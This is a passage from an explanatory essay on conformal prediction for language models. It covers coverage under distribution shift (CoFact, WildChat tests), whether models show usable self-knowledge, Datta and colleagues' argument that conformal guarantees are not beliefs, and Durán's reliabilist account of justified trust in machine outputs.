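| CoFact | 89.5% | 71.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% |

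The third row shows the method of Tibshirani and colleagues with estimated weights. Estimating the weights can fail even under a constant shift, where this method missed the medical target by four points. CoFact came within about a point of the target for all four patterns of change that Hu and colleagues simulated.

Another test used 1,450 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, with the earlier half for calibration and the later half for testing. The fixed threshold stayed below the target most of the time. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 steps and came close to the target after about 150.

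CoFact needs a steady supply of new prompts to learn from, but they don't need labels. Its theory assumes that the truth of a given claim in a given answer doesn't change, that the frequency of any kind of prompt grows by at most a fixed factor, and that a logistic formula can represent the ratios between new and old frequencies. Under these assumptions, the guarantee applies to the failure rate averaged over many steps. The gap between this average and the target shrinks with more steps and more calibration texts, but more slowly if the mix of prompts changes a lot.

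When someone grades each answer soon after the system gives it, a method by Gibbs and Candès can adjust the error level after every success or failure. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the results depended heavily on the size of these adjustments. With the size Gibbs and Candès recommend, the filter kept only about a fifth of the medical claims.

### A test without new labels

All these repairs work from outside the model. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust when unfamiliar questions arrive, but a model with usable self-knowledge should become less confident about them before anyone grades its answers. Researchers could test this by calibrating the threshold on familiar questions and then applying it unchanged to unfamiliar ones. They would need labels to grade the results, but they wouldn't give those labels to the model or use them to adjust the threshold.

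Ordinary conformal sets can grow on unfamiliar questions even though the threshold is fixed, but only if the model spreads its probability across more options. Take the earlier rule of keeping every option with a probability of at least 17%. A familiar question with probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% gets a set of one. If the model's probabilities on an unfamiliar question are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the set grows to four without any new labels. But if the model gives 90% to one option on unfamiliar questions too, and is right on only 60% of them, the sets stay at one option and coverage is 60%.

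In the experiments, this adjustment was often insufficient. Lin and colleagues' main test used the models' own probabilities as scores, so greater uncertainty on a new subject could already enlarge the sets. Coverage still fell well below the target on some pairs of subjects for every model. The median pair is less informative because each pair appears in both directions. Moving from an easy subject to a hard one tends to lower coverage, and moving back tends to raise it, so the median could be near 90% even if the scores didn't adjust at all.

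These shortfalls don't prove that the models lacked self-knowledge. Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right and it gives four options 60%, 16%, 12% and 12%. The 17% rule keeps only the first option, so coverage on such questions is 60%. If such questions become more common, overall coverage falls even though the model's probabilities are still exactly right. The randomized adaptive score described earlier would avoid this, since exact probabilities would then give 90% coverage on every question. Lin and colleagues also tried an adaptive score and found similar shortfalls, but their version wasn't randomized, so those shortfalls don't prove a lack of self-knowledge either.

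Answer length also affects the results of claim filtering. If each claim that passes the filter has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, then a text with ten such claims has a 90% chance of containing no errors, and a text with twenty has an 82% chance. Hu and colleagues' medical shift favoured longer answers, so some of the drop to 81% could have occurred even if the scores were equally accurate for every claim.

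To pass the test, the model's scores should keep coverage steady when the mix reverses, and their sets should stay clearly smaller than sets built from random scores and grow mainly on the questions the model is likely to get wrong. Steady coverage alone wouldn't be enough, because random scores would also keep 90% coverage on multiple-choice questions.

A model that passed would have usable information about its likely errors, but not necessarily privileged self-knowledge. Lin and colleagues' classifier recognizes a new subject from the question alone, without access to the answering model. If such a classifier predicted the errors as well as the model's confidence did, the model would have only information that an outsider could also get. Kadavath and colleagues' early results call for caution even about the weaker claim that the model has usable information, since their largest model's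 predictions of its own success carried over poorly from trivia to another task.

### Whether a coverage guarantee can be a belief

The conformal set for a question can change because other people have started asking harder questions, although a belief about that question normally shouldn't. In the worked example, option C had a probability of 12% and missed the 17% cut-off. If the developer recalibrates for a harder mix, the cut-off might fall to 10%, and C would enter the set even though neither the model's probability for C nor the relation between the question and its answer would have changed.

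*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with split conformal prediction. In its example, the outcome for an input x between 0 and 1 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 + x. This holds in two populations, but the inputs are evenly spread in one and mostly low in the other. The score is the outcome's distance from zero. With a 90% target and plenty of calibration data, the interval for the same x is about ±2.5 in the first population and ±2.1 in the second.

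The discrepancy arises partly because the score does not account for outcomes varying more at high values of x. Dividing the distance by 1 + x would give both populations the same threshold, and the interval for a given x would no longer depend on the mix. More generally, the better a score reflects how uncertainty differs between questions, the less the sets need to change with the mix. A developer who already had such a score would have much of what the no-new-labels test is meant to detect.

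Beliefs expressed as probabilities can also be updated and combined. When a doctor learns a test result, Bayes' theorem gives her a new probability for each diagnosis. No corresponding rule gives the new coverage of a conformal set, so a developer would have to calibrate on graded cases that include the test result. The developer also can't multiply coverage figures to find the chance that several sets all contain a right answer. If two sets each have 90% coverage, that chance could be anywhere from 80%, if they never fail together, to 90%, if they always do. If an AI agent's plan requires ten correct steps, and each step has its own set with 90% coverage, the chance could be as low as zero, because each set might fail on a different tenth of occasions.

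The natural way to turn the ranks into probabilities is to wait until n numbers have arrived, then give the next one a 1/(n + 1) chance of falling in each of the intervals they divide the line into. Those chances are right when averaged over all possible data. But Datta and colleagues use a result from Lane and Sudderth (1975) to show that if someone holds them as beliefs after seeing the numbers, at every n, no ordinary probability distribution over the whole sequence, with the order of the numbers irrelevant, can produce all those beliefs. Someone who holds them is also exposed to a Dutch book, a collection of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

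The Dutch book doesn't affect coverage, and it applies only after someone has converted the sets into probabilities and carried those forward. It is also a weak reason to deny that something is a belief, since people's beliefs are often inconsistent too. The lack of an updating rule is a better reason, because a belief about a question should respond to evidence about that question, and a threshold changes only when the developer recalibrates it.

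Datta and colleagues recommend using a probabilistic model to carry uncertainty from one step to the next, and applying conformal prediction only to the final output, as a guardrail. Their argument is about what the conformal procedure produces, so it doesn't settle whether the language model's own probabilities amount to beliefs.

### Justified trust in an output

A user may not need the guarantee to be anyone's belief. According to reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman developed, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán applies this idea to machine learning. He argues that people can be justified in believing an output without seeing how the algorithm computed it, because of evidence external to the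 algorithm, such as validation against real data, a record of past success, expert knowledge and scientific debate.

A coverage guarantee fits this account well. Someone who knows that a system's sets contain a right answer for 90% of questions like hers has good reason to expect one in the next set. That reason is equally good whether the reliability comes from the model or from the threshold.

Durán doesn't think accuracy is sufficient, though. He discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify about 1,850 identity photographs as criminal or non-criminal, which reportedly reached about 95% accuracy. A developer could calibrate that network and obtain a valid coverage guarantee for the labels in the collection. The guarantee still wouldn't justify using a stranger's face to conclude that he is a criminal, since no accepted theory connects criminality with facial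 features.

He also points out that a system may be reliable only in some settings. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' judgments. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove an error, but it shows why we can't simply assume that a system's record in one setting will hold in another.

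Suppose a user has seen the 90% figure and doesn't know that the mix of questions has been reversed. She is being reasonable, but the process she relies on now succeeds only 67.5% of the time, so a strict reliabilist may say that her belief is no longer justified. The verdict also depends on whether we describe the process as "this system", which was 90% reliable before the change, or as "this system on hard questions", which was always only 60% reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it closely resembles the reference class problem. In practice, the guarantee justifies her trust only if she also has reason to think that her questions resemble the graded ones and that the labels were sound.

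Durán's account is about what people are justified in believing, so it doesn't show that the model knows anything. Someone who reads a reliable thermometer can know the temperature even though the thermometer doesn't. A bolder reliabilist could argue that if a language model has beliefs and reliably gets a subject right, it knows that subject. She could add that knowing something doesn't require knowing that one knows it.

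That argument would need evidence about the model's own answers. Coverage doesn't provide this evidence, because sets built from random guesses can have coverage too. The argument also wouldn't establish self-knowledge, which would require a reliable way for the model to tell which of its answers are right.
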